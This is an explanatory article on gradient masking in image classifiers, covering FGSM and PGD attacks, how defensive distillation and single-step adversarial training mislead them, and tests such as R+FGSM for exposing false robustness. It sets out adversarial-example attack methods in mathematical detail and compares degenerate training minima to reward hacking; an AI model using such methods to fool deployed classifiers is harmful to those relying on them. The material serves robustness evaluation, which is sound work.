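# Gradient obfuscation as a defence against adversarial examples: how it misleads attacks and how to test for it

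## Adversarial examples, gradients and what it means to mask them

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list, such as cat, dog or lorry. Most classifiers today are neural networks. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues described how a slight change to a picture, often too small for a person to notice, can make such a network give it the wrong label. The changed picture is called an adversarial example. Wrong labels can do harm, for instance in a car that reads road signs or a filter that looks for malware, and researchers have proposed many defences against adversarial examples.

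Attackers usually find adversarial examples by following a gradient, a calculation of which small changes to a picture most increase the classifier's error. A defence can stop such an attack by making the classifier label slightly altered pictures correctly. It can also stop the attack by making the gradient useless to the attacker, even though the pictures that fool the classifier all still exist. The general term for this is gradient masking, and in a test it is easy to mistake for real robustness.

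### The loss, its gradient and the budget

The image $x$ is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, $y$ is its true label and $h(x)$ is the classifier's output. The loss $L(h(x), y)$ is a number that measures how wrong the output is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. A probability of 0.9 means a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.13 means a loss of about 2. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it.

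The input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. It points in the direction in which a very small change to the image raises the loss fastest. It may not predict the effect of larger changes, because it describes the loss only at $x$ itself.

Without a limit on the change the task would be trivial, since the attacker could swap the cat for a picture of a dog. The limit is the perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, and most work measures it with the l-infinity norm, the largest change to any single value:

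$$\|x' - x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon$$

Limiting the $L_\infty$ distance caps the change to each pixel but not the number of pixels that change, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They also use the $L_0$ distance, which counts changed pixels, and the $L_2$ distance, which is the straight-line distance. None of the three perfectly measures how different two images look to people.

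A common budget for small colour photographs is 8/255 on the 0-to-1 scale. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change a value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, which nobody would notice. But a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, and the attacker may change all of them at once. Suppose the loss changes at a rate of 0.02 per unit for each value. Changing one value by 8/255 then changes the loss by about 0.0006. Changing all 3,072, each in the direction that raises the loss, raises it by about 1.9 if the loss is linear over that distance. This is enough to cut the probability of the true label from 0.9 to about 0.13.

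### Two attacks: FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, carries out that calculation in one step:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(h(x), y)\right)$$

In FGSM, the attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry and moves each input value by the full budget $\epsilon$ in the direction of that sign. If the loss were exactly linear with gradient $g$, a change $\delta$ would add $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$ to it. When no $\delta_i$ may exceed $\epsilon$ in size, the largest possible sum is $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, which the attacker reaches by setting each $\delta_i$ to $\epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_i)$. FGSM is therefore the best attack on a linear loss, but its strength on any other loss depends on how good the linear approximation is.

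Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(h(x_t), y)\right)\right)$$

Each round computes the gradient at the current point, moves every value by the step size $\alpha$, and then applies the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$, which clips any value that is more than $\epsilon$ from the original or outside the range from 0 to 1. (Many implementations start from a random point within the budget instead of from $x$.) With a step of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, the pixel value of 120 reaches 128 after four steps if the sign of its gradient stays positive. The projection then holds it there. If the sign flips on a later step, the value comes back down, so the extra computation lets the attack correct earlier steps.

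Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, set the step size to at least $\epsilon/k$ for $k$ steps, so that the attack can cover the whole budget. They note that iterative attacks cause more errors than single-step ones for the same budget, but their examples transfer less well to other models. Both kinds of attack depend on the gradient, so a small, sharply curved patch of the loss around the image (a curvature artefact) is enough to send the FGSM step the wrong way.

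### White-box and black-box access

A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, its weights and any defence around it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) assume the attacker knows all of this except the outcomes of a defence's random choices. The attacker does know the probability of each outcome.

A black-box attacker works without the target's gradients. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) studied an attacker who sees only the label that the target gives to each submitted input. They used those labels to train a substitute model, computed adversarial examples using the substitute's gradients, and sent them to the target. The method works because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that a picture that fools one model often fools another with the same task. A network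 hosted by MetaMind, an online deep learning service, misclassified 84.24% of the pictures they made this way.

A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, because they can ignore the weights and just send queries. The best white-box attack is therefore at least as strong as the best black-box attack. If a black-box attack does better in an evaluation, the white-box attack it was compared with was a poor one.

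Papernot and colleagues recorded a case of this in a classifier of handwritten digits. They trained it partly on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.15, then attacked it with a budget of 0.3. Examples computed from the model's own gradients succeeded 10.12% of the time, while examples computed on a substitute model, which requires less knowledge of the target, succeeded 38.54% of the time. When they trained with a budget of 0.3 instead, the gap nearly disappeared, with success rates of 0.91% using the model's own gradients and 1.31% using the substitute.

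### What a failed attack proves

Suppose a tester runs PGD with a budget of 8/255 on 1,000 test images and the model still classifies 600 of them correctly. Its robust accuracy under that attack is 60%. For each of the other 400, the tester has an image within the budget that the model misclassifies. For each of the 600, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or the attack missed it. A better attack can find more adversarial examples, but the ones already found still count, so 60% is an upper bound on the model's accuracy under the best possible attack. Carlini and Wagner add that the bound may be useless if the attack is weak and fails often.

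A certified guarantee is a mathematical proof that no change to a given image within the budget can alter the model's label. The share of test images with such a proof and a correct label is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, so no future attack can reduce accuracy below it. An image without a proof may still be safe, since the proof method may be too coarse. Proofs are much harder to obtain than attacks, but an estimate cannot replace one. CLEVER is a score meant to indicate how large a perturbation must be to fool a model. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) shows that useless gradients can make this score too high, just as they can make an attack fail, so the score is not a true lower bound on the perturbation size.

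### Where the term comes from

Papernot and colleagues introduced the term "gradient masking" in a paper on black-box attacks, which circulated from February 2016 and appeared at a conference in April 2017. They used it for defences that produce a model without useful gradients. In their example, a defender replaces a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a picture by its closest match in the training data and so has no gradient to follow. An attacker can still build a smoothed version of the classifier, compute adversarial examples on that version, and use them against the original.

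*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, a survey from November 2016, credits the black-box paper with the term but ties it more closely to training. Some defences penalise large gradients during training, which flattens the model's output in a tiny neighbourhood of each training image. An attacker then can't tell from the gradient how to change the image, but the model still makes wrong predictions a little further away. The survey concludes that adversarial examples transferred from a substitute model can defeat any defence of this sort, because the substitute wasn't trained with the penalty.

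The term "gradient masking" has since broadened. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* applies it to gradients that are too small, too noisy or pointed in the wrong direction, whether or not the defender intended this. Athalye and colleagues coined "obfuscated gradients" for the narrower case in which the masking results from a defence's design.

### Defensive distillation

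The first well-known case is older than the term. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted a technique that Hinton and colleagues had devised for compressing large networks into small ones. It turns on the softmax, the final layer of a classifier, which converts raw scores called logits, $z_i$, into probabilities:

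$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. A high temperature spreads the probability more evenly over the labels. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature and uses its output probabilities as new, softer labels for the training images. The defender then trains a second network of the same design on those labels at the same temperature, and sets the temperature back to 1 when using it on new images.

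Papernot and colleagues tested the defence on MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. The attack, JSMA, changes a few pixels by a large amount to reach a chosen wrong label. They reported that at a temperature of 100 its success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while accuracy on clean images barely changed. They also found that the gradients had shrunk by factors of up to $10^{30}$, which they took to explain the improved resilience. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also withstood FGSM.

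The 2015 paper showed that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the output less sensitive to every pixel. This left a gap in the theory, because the temperature goes back to 1 before anyone attacks the model. Papernot and colleagues expected the lower sensitivity to persist in the weights, but said this needed further formal analysis.

In defensive distillation, the softmax divides the logits by a temperature $T$ during training, so the network learns logits about $T$ times larger to compensate. In a replication at a temperature of 100, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the average total size of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482. When the temperature is set back to 1, the softmax exponentiates these larger logits without first scaling them down.

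Take a top label that leads the runner-up by 5. The runner-up is then $e^{-5}$ times as probable, a little under 1%. Multiply the logits by 100 and the lead is 500, which makes the runner-up $e^{-500}$ times as probable, or about $10^{-217}$. A 32-bit number can't hold anything so small, and the computer rounds it to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_i (p_i - y_i)\,\nabla_x z_i$$

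where $y_i$ is 1 for the true label and 0 for the rest. Once the softmax has saturated on the true label, every $p_i$ equals $y_i$ and the whole sum is zero. FGSM takes the sign of zero, which is zero, and hands back the original picture.

To repair the attack, Carlini and Wagner only had to divide the logits by $T$ again before computing the gradient and make two minor changes to JSMA. The modified attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of MNIST images while changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network. Another version of JSMA uses the logits directly, which avoids the saturated softmax. It still failed against distillation because it gives equal weight to changes in all the logits, including those of labels too improbable to matter, and larger logits magnify this mistake.

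A month later, Carlini and Wagner published the full study, with three new attacks, one for each distance measure, that work on the logits and avoid the softmax. All three succeeded on 100% of the distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 images they tried. On MNIST they also varied the temperature from 1 to 100. JSMA succeeded less often as the temperature rose, just as the defence's inventors had found, but the average distance to the nearest adversarial example found by the new $L_2$ attack showed no trend (a correlation of −0.05). They concluded that distillation added almost nothing. That is slightly too harsh for CIFAR-10, where the average $L_2$ distance rose from 0.33 to 0.60, but the defence still failed on every image tried. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn (2019)* later reported that much simpler attacks get past distillation too.

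Dividing the logits by $T$ did not make FGSM succeed, and Carlini and Wagner said that they could not explain why. Papernot and colleagues, several of whom had invented the defence, trained distilled MNIST models at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM failed when run on these models directly, but FGSM examples made on an undistilled substitute fooled them at every temperature. Adversarial examples within reach of FGSM therefore existed, and saturation can't be the only reason that single-step attacks failed to find them. *Extending Defensive Distillation (2017)* revised the defence to drop the high temperature, keeping $T$ at 1 throughout.

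Saturation can occur without any defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes ordinary networks, trained on voting datasets, that often gave one of the two labels a probability of exactly 1. The limits of floating-point arithmetic then reduced the attack's gradients to zero, and the networks looked robust until the researchers changed the attack's loss function.

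## How small artefacts near an image mislead a gradient step

Defensive distillation stopped attacks by shrinking the gradient to zero. A gradient of ordinary size can also mislead an attack if a curvature artefact near the image points it in the wrong direction. Tramèr and colleagues found this problem in a network whose developers had trained it to resist attacks but had not meant to hide its gradients.

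### Two minima of the same objective

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples generated during the training itself. The ideal version looks for the model $h$ with the lowest average loss at the worst point within the budget around each image:

$$\min_h \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(h(x'), y)\right]$$

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, and approximating it with many gradient steps per image makes training much slower. Single-step adversarial training takes a shortcut and puts the FGSM image $x^{adv}$ in its place:

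$$\min_h \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(h(x^{adv}), y)\right]$$

The trouble is that $x^{adv}$ depends on $h$, because FGSM follows the gradient of the model in training. Changing the weights changes the attack along with the loss. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a sufficiently flexible model can therefore minimise this objective in at least two very different ways. One is to be robust:

$$L(h(x^{adv}), y) \approx \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(h(x'), y) \approx 0$$

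Here the single step finds roughly the worst point within the budget, and the loss is low even there. The other way is to have a loss that the gradient at $x$ approximates badly:

$$L(h(x^{adv}), y) \ll \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(h(x'), y)$$

In this case the single step lands on a harmless point, although another point within the same budget has a high loss. The training objective contains only the left-hand side, so it doesn't distinguish between the two models. Tramèr and colleagues call the second solution a degenerate minimum and compare it to reward hacking, in which a learning system meets its formal goal in a way its designer didn't intend.

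The model they examined came from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. It was an Inception v3 network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. During training, Kurakin and colleagues replaced half of each batch of 32 images with adversarial ones and drew the budget for each at random, up to 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. Their attack was a variant of FGSM that steps towards the label the model considers least likely, $y_{LL}$, where FGSM steps away from the true one:

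$$x^{adv} = x - \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(h(x), y_{LL})\right)$$

Against this attack, at a budget of 16, the model's first choice of label was right for 73.9% of the test images, compared with 29.5% for an ordinary Inception v3. The training lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point. But when Kurakin and colleagues took 20 small steps towards the least likely label, accuracy fell to 1.5%, hardly better than the ordinary network's 0.7%. Nearly every image still had an adversarial example within the budget. Kurakin and colleagues thought that resisting such attacks might take much larger models. Another possible explanation is the degenerate minimum, in which the network had found an easier way to meet the objective.

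Kurakin and colleagues had also noticed another way for a model to reach a low single-step loss. Models trained on FGSM examples classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones, and they concluded that these models had learned to infer the true label from the perturbation, which FGSM computes from that label. They called this label leaking. Label leaking would also satisfy the second condition, but it is a poor explanation for the Inception v3 result, because the least-likely-label attack never uses the true label. Tramèr and colleagues add that single-step examples computed on the trained model were easier to classify even for undefended networks, which could not have learned to exploit label leaking, so the attack itself had become weaker.

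### A one-dimensional example

A single line through the image is enough to show how a tiny artefact can do this. Let $d$ be the distance moved along the line, with the image at $d = 0$, and let $L(d)$ be the loss relative to its value at the image. The numbers here are invented for illustration:

$$L(d) = d - A\,\frac{d}{s}\,e^{-d^2/(2s^2)}, \qquad A = 0.006, \quad s = 0.002$$

The budget is 0.031, about 8/255. The first term is a steady slope, so the attacker should move right, to $d = 0.031$, where the loss is 0.031. The second term is the artefact. It never adds or subtracts more than about 0.0036, and it has all but vanished at a distance of 0.01, a third of the way to the edge of the budget. Its effect on the slope is another matter:

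$$L'(d) = 1 - \frac{A}{s}\left(1 - \frac{d^2}{s^2}\right)e^{-d^2/(2s^2)}$$

At the image, the slope is $1 - 3 = -2$. The artefact reverses the slope's sign out to about 0.0015 on either side.

| Position $d$ | Loss $L(d)$ | Slope $L'(d)$ |
|---|---|---|
| −0.0310 | −0.0310 | 1.0 |
| −0.0155 | −0.0155 | 1.0 |
| −0.0031 | −0.0003 | 2.3 |
| −0.0015 | 0.0019 | 0.0 |
| 0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 0.0015 | −0.0019 | 0.0 |
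| 0.0155 | 0.0155 | 1.0 |
| 0.0310 | 0.0310 | 1.0 |

With a slope of −2, the loss initially rises to the left, so FGSM moves the full budget in that direction, to $d = -0.031$. A linear forecast puts the loss there at 0.062, but the actual loss is −0.031, which is the lowest anywhere within the budget and worse for the attacker than leaving the image unchanged. The gradient is accurate near the image, where a step of 0.001 to the left raises the loss to about 0.0017. The full step fails because the slope doesn't stay the same over a distance 31 times as long.

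PGD fails here even though it recomputes the gradient at every step. Starting at the image with a step size of 0.0031, a tenth of the budget, it moves left to −0.0031. The slope there is 2.3, so it steps right, back to the image, where the slope is −2 again. It repeats these two steps until the attacker stops the run. Smaller steps only change where it gets stuck. With a step size of 0.001, PGD climbs the small hump at −0.0015 and moves back and forth across the top, where the loss never exceeds 0.002.

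Suppose the attacker first uses half of the budget on a random step, which lands at either 0.0155 or −0.0155. The slope is 1 at both points, so the gradient correctly points to the right, and the attacker uses the other half of the budget to step that way. This second step reaches the best point, 0.031, if it starts from 0.0155, but returns to the image if it starts from −0.0155. The method therefore works half the time on a line, and a few repeats will almost certainly find the adversarial example.

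PGD works better on real images than on this line. The 20-step attack on the Inception v3 network started at the image and still fooled the model almost every time. An attack on an image can change many pixel values, so it has many directions to move in, and it probably leaves the artefact through one of these after a few small steps.

An FGSM step can also lower the loss in real networks. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) discusses "abnormal adversarial examples", which have a lower loss than the original image. These become more common when catastrophic overfitting begins, which is when a network in single-step adversarial training suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks.

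### Measurements before and after training

Tramèr and colleagues compared an ordinary Inception v3 network with the adversarially trained one on 1,000 random test images. They mainly measured the approximation ratio, which is the loss that the single-step attack reaches divided by the highest loss possible within the budget. They couldn't compute the true maximum, so they used the loss from an iterative attack instead. They report that the single step got "within 19% of the optimum loss" on the ordinary network and that the ratio dropped to 7% on the adversarially trained one.

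That wording is ambiguous, but the other figures Tramèr and colleagues report make sense only if the ratio is the share of the maximum loss that the attack reached. On this reading, the single step reached 19% of the iterative attack's loss before training and 7% after it. On one handwritten-digit model the ratio fell from 17% to 0% after adversarial training, which they describe as a worse linear approximation, and they later describe a rise from 8% to 14% as an improvement. If "within 19%" literally meant that the attack fell only 19% short, a drop to 7% would mean that training had made the attack better, and they conclude the opposite. The true shares of the maximum may be lower than 19% and 7%, because the iterative attack may itself have missed the maximum.

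A single step that reached 19% of the iterative attack's loss still made the ordinary network misclassify 69.6% of images. A small share can be enough because cross-entropy has no upper limit, and an iterative attack can keep raising it long after the label has changed. Suppose the iterative attack reaches a loss of 10 on both networks. A 19% share is then a loss of 1.9, which gives the true label a probability of about 0.15. A 7% share is a loss of 0.7 and a probability of about 0.5, so the network probably still predicts the true label.

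A second architecture, Inception ResNet v2, gave similar ratios of 17% with ordinary training and 8% with adversarial training. Among the digit models, the ratio fell proportionally least in a plain fully connected network, from 49% to 16%. Tramèr and colleagues found that this network stayed close to linear, which the theory would predict, since a nearly linear model can mislead FGSM only slightly.

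They also compared the directions of the single-step and multi-step perturbations using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.13 on the ordinary network and 0.02 on the trained one. If both attacks changed every pixel value by the full budget, a cosine of 0.13 would mean that they agreed on the sign of the change for 56.5% of the values, and 0.02 would mean 51%. Tossing a coin would give 50%. The agreement was never strong, which limits how much this measure can show by itself, but after training almost nothing of it was left. (The contrast can be much sharper: Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded a fall from 0.82 to 0.00 within 100 training batches on a CIFAR-10 network.)

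A flat loss near the image does not explain the low ratios and low cosines. Flatness was a natural suspicion because saturation had flattened the loss in distillation, but Tramèr and colleagues found that the average gradient norm had grown, from 0.10 on the ordinary network to 0.17 on the trained one. Computing the gradient more precisely, or rescaling the logits as Carlini and Wagner did, doesn't help an attacker here, because the gradient is already accurate at the image but doesn't reflect the loss farther away, where the step lands.

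The artefacts also affect images unevenly, which averages don't show. For 500 correctly classified images, Tramèr and colleagues searched for up to 100 perturbations that were perpendicular to one another, aligned as closely as possible with the gradient, and able to fool the model. On the ordinary network they found more than 50 for 30% of the images. On the trained network, at budgets of 10 and above, they found none for about 80% of the images, but 90 or more for most of the rest. The gradient was therefore a good guide on only a minority of images. Robustness can't explain the 80%, because the trained network classified only 1.5% of images correctly under the iterative attack at a budget of 16.

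### What the loss surface looks like

To make the artefacts visible, Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss of the trained network over a flat, two-dimensional slice through a test image:

$$x^* = x + \epsilon_1 \cdot g + \epsilon_2 \cdot g^{\perp}$$

Here $g$ is the sign of the model's own gradient at $x$, and $g^{\perp}$ is a perpendicular direction. The two horizontal axes give the distances $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ from the image along these directions, and the height is the loss. A zoomed-in version shows that the surface curves sharply near the image, and the slope there is a poor guide to the surface in the wider view. The same pattern appears in their plots for other photographs and for a model of handwritten digits.

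The second direction is the signed gradient of a different Inception model, whose adversarial examples were already known to fool this one. The plots therefore show that a direction leading to high loss exists alongside the misleading one, but not how hard it would be to find without the other model. They also cover only a handful of images and two of a very large number of directions, so they illustrate the averages above but can't replace them.

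Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, drew similar plots with a random second direction for a CIFAR-10 network they trained on FGSM examples. Early in training, the surface had no sharp curvature, and FGSM and PGD raised the average loss by similar amounts at a budget of 8/255. Late in training, the surface bent sharply near the image, and PGD raised the loss far more than FGSM. They also found that the average loss on this network didn't rise steadily as they lengthened the FGSM step. The loss did rise steadily when they trained the same architecture on PGD examples, and the surface stayed free of sharp bends throughout training.

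The PGD-trained network is close to the robust solution of the training objective. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) describes a paradox that follows from this. Adversarial training that gives real robustness lowers the curvature of the loss, so a simple attack does about as well as a complex one. On ordinary networks, PGD with 20 steps is much more effective than FGSM. A robust model should therefore show only a small gap between the two attacks, but the gap was large for the Inception v3 network, with accuracies of 73.9% and 1.5%.

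### A random step before the gradient

If the misleading region is small, the attacker can leave it before asking for directions. Tramèr and colleagues turned this idea into an attack, R+FGSM, that needs only one gradient:

$$x' = x + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{0}, \mathbf{I})\right)$$

$$x^{adv} = x' + (\epsilon - \alpha) \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x'} L(h(x'), y)\right)$$

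The first line moves each pixel value up or down by $\alpha$ with equal probability, using the sign of a random number drawn for that value from a normal distribution centred on zero. The second line computes the gradient at the new point $x'$ and moves each value by the remaining $\epsilon - \alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign. Tramèr and colleagues set $\alpha$ to half of $\epsilon$.

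Luck decided the outcome in one dimension, but it hardly matters for an image with 3,072 values. The random signs will agree with any given direction on about half of those values, give or take a few dozen. A value ends up a full $\epsilon$ from the original if the two steps agree, and returns to where it began if they disagree.

On a linear loss this would be a wasteful attack. The random step changes the loss by zero on average and the gradient step covers only half the distance, so the expected rise is half that of FGSM. Any advantage for R+FGSM is therefore evidence that the loss is not linear. For ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues used the version that steps towards the least likely label, with a budget of 16/256 and 10,000 random test images. These are the percentages of images for which the model's first choice was wrong:

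| Attack | Inception v3, ordinary | Inception v3, adversarially trained | Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 22.0 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
| One gradient step | 69.6 | 26.6 | 50.7 | 21.4 |
| Random step, then gradient step | 80.0 | 64.8 | 56.3 | 37.5 |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3 | 58.3 | 69.9 | 41.6 |

On the adversarially trained Inception v3, one gradient step raised the error by less than five points over clean images. With R+FGSM, which spends half the budget on a random step before the gradient step, the error rose to 64.8%. Both attacks used the same weights, budget and number of gradient computations, so the extra errors came from where the attacker computed the gradient. R+FGSM also did better on both ordinary networks, though by much less, and Tramèr and colleagues infer that the loss is generally less smooth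 near the data.

The most striking comparison is with an attack that takes two gradient steps. Both attacks finish with a gradient step computed away from the image, but one uses the first half of its budget on a random step and the other on a step along the gradient at the image. The attack with the random step did better, by 64.8% to 58.3%, a difference far too large to be chance on 10,000 images. This is what Tramèr and colleagues mean when they call the model's local gradients "worse than random directions" for finding adversarial examples. Their claim concerns the gradient at the image. The gradient at $x'$ clearly helped produce the 64.8%, which was not the result of random noise alone.

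The claim also holds for only one of the two adversarially trained ImageNet models. On the other, Inception ResNet v2, two gradient steps produced 41.6% error, compared with 37.5% for the random start. Following the gradient for half the budget was still useful on that model, even though following it for the whole budget barely raised the error (21.4%, against 19.8% on clean images). Gradient masking is a matter of degree, and a gradient that works better than a random direction may still be very misleading.

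The results on handwritten digits were similar, with one exception. At a budget of 0.3, the random step raised the error of four adversarially trained models from 2.2% to 14.8%, from 3.7% to 17.1%, from 4.3% to 40.6% and from 25.5% to 47.5%. It lowered the error of a fifth, which ignored a random part of each image during training, from 11.6% to 11.1%. The random step made little difference on digit models without adversarial training, and slightly weakened the attack on one of them.

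R+FGSM is still a weak attack. It leaves the trained Inception v3 with an accuracy of 35.2% (an error of 64.8%), far above the 1.5% accuracy that Kurakin and colleagues measured with 20 steps at nearly the same perturbation budget. R+FGSM is useful because it takes little compute to show that the single-step result was misleading.

### Wrong direction or wrong length

Tramèr and colleagues attribute the failure to the direction of the gradient at the image. Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, attribute it to the length of the step. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with a single-step method and a budget of 8/255, then tested 100 points along the FGSM direction for each image. After the networks lost their robustness to PGD, they classified many images correctly at the full step but misclassified them at a shorter step in the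 same direction. The squared norm of the gradient had risen to about 35 times its earlier level, so these surfaces weren't flat either.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the direction was sound and that training on steps of one fixed length caused the problem. Their networks differ from the Inception model in size, data and training method, and each account may be right about its own models. Both shapes also satisfy the condition for a degenerate minimum, which requires only that the loss after the single step be much lower than the maximum loss within the budget.

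One of the networks in *SORA* appears to have had both faults. Teymourian and colleagues trained it at a budget of 8/255, then measured its accuracy under FGSM steps of many lengths, including negative ones, which go against the gradient. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255, so the longer step was the weaker attack. Accuracy also dropped sharply at −6/255, although that step should have lowered the loss.

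Testing several step lengths along the gradient would expose the models that Kim and colleagues describe. In the one-dimensional example it would find nothing, because the loss to the left never rises above 0.002 and every step longer than about 0.003 lowers it. There, the attacker has to compute the gradient at a different point.

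## How training creates the artefacts and how it can avoid them

Measurements on a finished network, such as the Inception v3 model, can't show when the misleading gradient appeared. Later researchers followed smaller networks through single-step adversarial training and found that the change is usually sudden. For many epochs (passes through the training images), the network resists single-step and multi-step attacks about equally well. Then its accuracy under multi-step attacks collapses, often within one epoch, while its accuracy under FGSM, a single-step attack, stays high and sometimes exceeds its accuracy on clean images. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, training moves from the robust solution to the degenerate one without anyone having to intend it.

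Single-step training had a poor reputation until 2020, when Wong, Rice and Kolter revived it in *Fast Is Better than Free*. They started each FGSM step from a random point within the budget, much as R+FGSM does. This could prevent the collapse, which their paper also described. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, found later that year that random starts work less well at larger budgets. They proposed a penalty on the curvature itself, based on a measure called GradAlign:

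$$\mathrm{GradAlign}(x) = \cos\left(\nabla_x L(h(x), y),\ \nabla_x L(h(x+\eta), y)\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is random noise, with each entry drawn uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. Training adds $\lambda(1 - \mathrm{GradAlign})$ to the loss, with a recommended weight of $\lambda = 0.2$. If the loss is linear within the budget, the gradient is the same everywhere and the penalty is zero. In the one-dimensional example above, the slope is −2 at the image but positive at about 95% of the points within the budget. Two numbers of opposite sign have a cosine of −1, so the penalty would nearly always take its maximum value. The drawback is that the penalty needs further gradient calculations for every batch.

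### A drift that hardly changes the training loss

A curvature penalty can prevent the collapse, but it doesn't explain why training moves away from a robust network after finding one. Pan studied this question in a single-author preprint by training a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and a budget of 8/255. Measured once per epoch, accuracy under ten steps of PGD (PGD-10) fell without warning from 45% after one epoch to 0.5% after the next.

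Pan therefore retrained the network and saved two sets of weights every 100 batches. One was the current weights, $w$. The other was an exponential moving average, $\bar{w}$, which keeps 99.95% of its old value after each batch and takes the remaining 0.05% from $w$, so it mostly reflects the last few thousand batches. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in three runs with different random seeds. These are the results for the current weights on either side of it:

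| Measurement | Last healthy checkpoint | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 accuracy | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the training attack and a PGD attack | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The averaged weights kept a PGD-10 accuracy of 44% to 46% throughout. The rise in clean accuracy fits Pan's reading that the training attack had stopped working, so the network was in effect training on clean images. Weak tests were also misleading, since accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while PGD with ten steps was breaking the network.

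Of the images that the network classified robustly at first, 16% failed at least 100 batches before the median image. In these images, the true label tended to have only a small lead over the runner-up.

To find out why training didn't correct the change, Pan moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones:

$$w(\alpha) = \bar{w} + \alpha\,(w - \bar{w}), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

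At each point on the line, Pan recomputed the FGSM attack and measured the training loss and PGD-10 accuracy, using 12 pairs of checkpoints from before and after the collapse. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level on every line. On the lines that ended after the collapse, the network lost 69% to 77% of its PGD-10 accuracy, and the steepest fall began between $\alpha = 0.6$ and $0.8$. Training changes the weights in proportion to the slope of the training loss, so where the loss is flat, it does little to move them back, however much robustness the network has lost.

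This partly agrees with the analysis by Tramèr and colleagues. The loss can stay flat only because the attack weakens as the network becomes more vulnerable, and they had warned that the training objective permits this. But Pan found that the training loss was no lower after the collapse, so the collapse brought no gain on that objective. Pan attributes the movement to random drift from one batch to the next, which largely cancels out in the average.

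The random-drift account is weakest for the network measured here. Pan's argument holds only if the drift has no lasting direction, but Pan says that in plain FGSM training it does have one, which eventually shifts the averaged weights too. The flat training loss explains why nothing reverses the drift, but what starts it remains unclear.

### Resetting to the averaged weights

In Pan's remedy, the training program measures PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images after each epoch. If accuracy is more than 8 percentage points below its best value so far, the program replaces the current weights with the averaged ones. Accuracy never fell by more than 6.5 points in healthy runs, and it fell by at least 9.6 points in the first bad epoch of every collapse.

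Pan tested this on a stronger single-step method with extra terms that keep the outputs on clean and attacked images close together. Pan measured accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of automatic attacks that includes a black-box one. Two of the four runs without resets collapsed to about 7.5% accuracy, while all four runs with resets finished between 50.2% and 50.6%.

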